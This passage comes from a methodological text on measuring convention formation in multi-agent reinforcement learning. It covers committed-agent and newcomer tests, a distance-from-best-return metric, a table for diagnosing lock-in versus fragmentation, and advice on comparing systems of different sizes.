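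The experimenter should run the test in both directions, because a healthy population should need few committed agents to adopt a better convention and many to adopt a worse one. If few are enough in both directions, the population is easy to manipulate. The experimenter should exclude the committed agents when measuring the new convention's share, and remove them afterwards to see whether the others keep using it.

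Replacing one agent with an untrained newcomer can help separate the influence of its partners from a loss of plasticity, as described earlier. Replacing a larger share at once shows how much of the population has to forget A before B can take over. In the earlier example, that share was about 91% when the reward was 12 for B and 10 for A. It would be about 67% if B's reward were 20. In a fragmented population, newcomers with partners in both groups can show whether either convention is spreading.

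In *Towards Zero-Shot Coordination between Teams of Agents*, Abderezaei, Lin and colleagues (2025) put unfamiliar agents into teams of two, three and five in the cooking game Overcooked. Performance fell as the share of unfamiliar teammates rose. Agents that had also trained with varied partners did better than agents trained only by self-play once enough teammates were unfamiliar, which in teams of five meant at least three. In a kitchen where agents could work independently, self-play agents did well even with unfamiliar teammates, so a newcomer test needs a task that requires coordination. The agents' policies were fixed, so the experiment measured how well they initially worked together, not whether they could adapt.

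A simpler indicator is the distance from the best known joint return:

(J_best − J) / (J_best − J_random)

The distance is 0 at the best known return and 1 at the return of agents that act at random. If a match gives a return of 10, the two halves from the opening example average 8 and agents that toss coins average 5, so the distance is 0.4. The population with one noisy convention also has a distance of 0.4, because the distance measures how much return is lost, regardless of the cause. The best known return, which serves as the reference, can also be too low. If every known run of the climbing game had ended at 7, the distance would be 0 and the outcome worth 11 would go unnoticed. In large systems, a good reference is often impossible to compute.

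### Reading the results together

The table describes typical results for tasks where agents should match. In tasks that require turn-taking or division of labour, the joint return should replace the success rates.

| Measure or test | Healthy stability | Lock-in | Fragmentation | Ongoing instability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success in usual encounters | High | Often high | High if camps rarely meet | Low or fluctuating |
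| Success between random pairs | High | High if there is one convention | Clearly lower than in usual encounters | Low or fluctuating |
| Effective number of conventions | Near 1 | Near 1, unless also fragmented | 2 or more | Changes over time |
| Policies late in training | Nearly constant | Nearly constant | Often constant within each camp | Keep changing |
| After brief noise | Returns to the convention | Returns to the convention | Camps usually return to their own conventions | Has no settled behaviour to return to |
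| After another convention improves | Moves to it | Stays, or moves far later than a new population | Camps may respond differently | Hard to predict |
| Distance from the best known return | Small, and small again after a change | Large, at least after a change | Grows with contact between camps | Varies |

Fragmentation and lock-in can occur together, so a population can fit more than one column. Measurements from a single point in training are not enough to distinguish a fragmented population from one that is still converging, so researchers should repeat them later in training.

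### Comparing systems of different sizes

Many measures change with N even if the agents coordinate equally well. Researchers should therefore report both the share of agents that succeed and the share of episodes in which all of them do. Comparing the two also shows whether failures are independent. If each of 32 agents succeeds 95% of the time, an all-agent success rate well above the 19% calculated earlier for independent failures would mean failures are concentrated in a few episodes, which suggests a shared cause.

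The reward scale should stay fixed, because summing rewards over more partners lowers the effective exploration rate, as explained earlier. If the real task sums rewards, the experiment should at least include a version that averages them, to show the effect of the scale.

Agents should also have equal experience at every team size. When one random pair meets at each step, ten times as many agents need ten times as many meetings. When every agent takes part in every episode, the number of episodes should stay the same. Papadopoulos and colleagues instead increased it from 1,000 for two agents to 385,281 for ten, to allow for the greater complexity of the larger game. This is a reasonable way to give each team a chance to learn, but it changes experience along with team size. Running the experiment both ways would show whether large teams coordinate worse or only need more training.

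Finally, each group size needs its own random baseline, and the way researchers adjust for it can change the apparent trend. In the Honey-Jar Game, the learners' CALT was 34% below the random score with two agents, 74% below with five and 57% below with ten. As a share of the distance between random play and perfect alternation, the shortfall was 32%, 24% and 7%. Ten agents therefore did worse relative to chance than two by the first calculation, but much better by the second. The second shortfall shrinks largely because the random score is close to zero in big groups, which leaves little room to fall below it. Papers should report the raw scores and the baseline for each N next to any adjusted figure.
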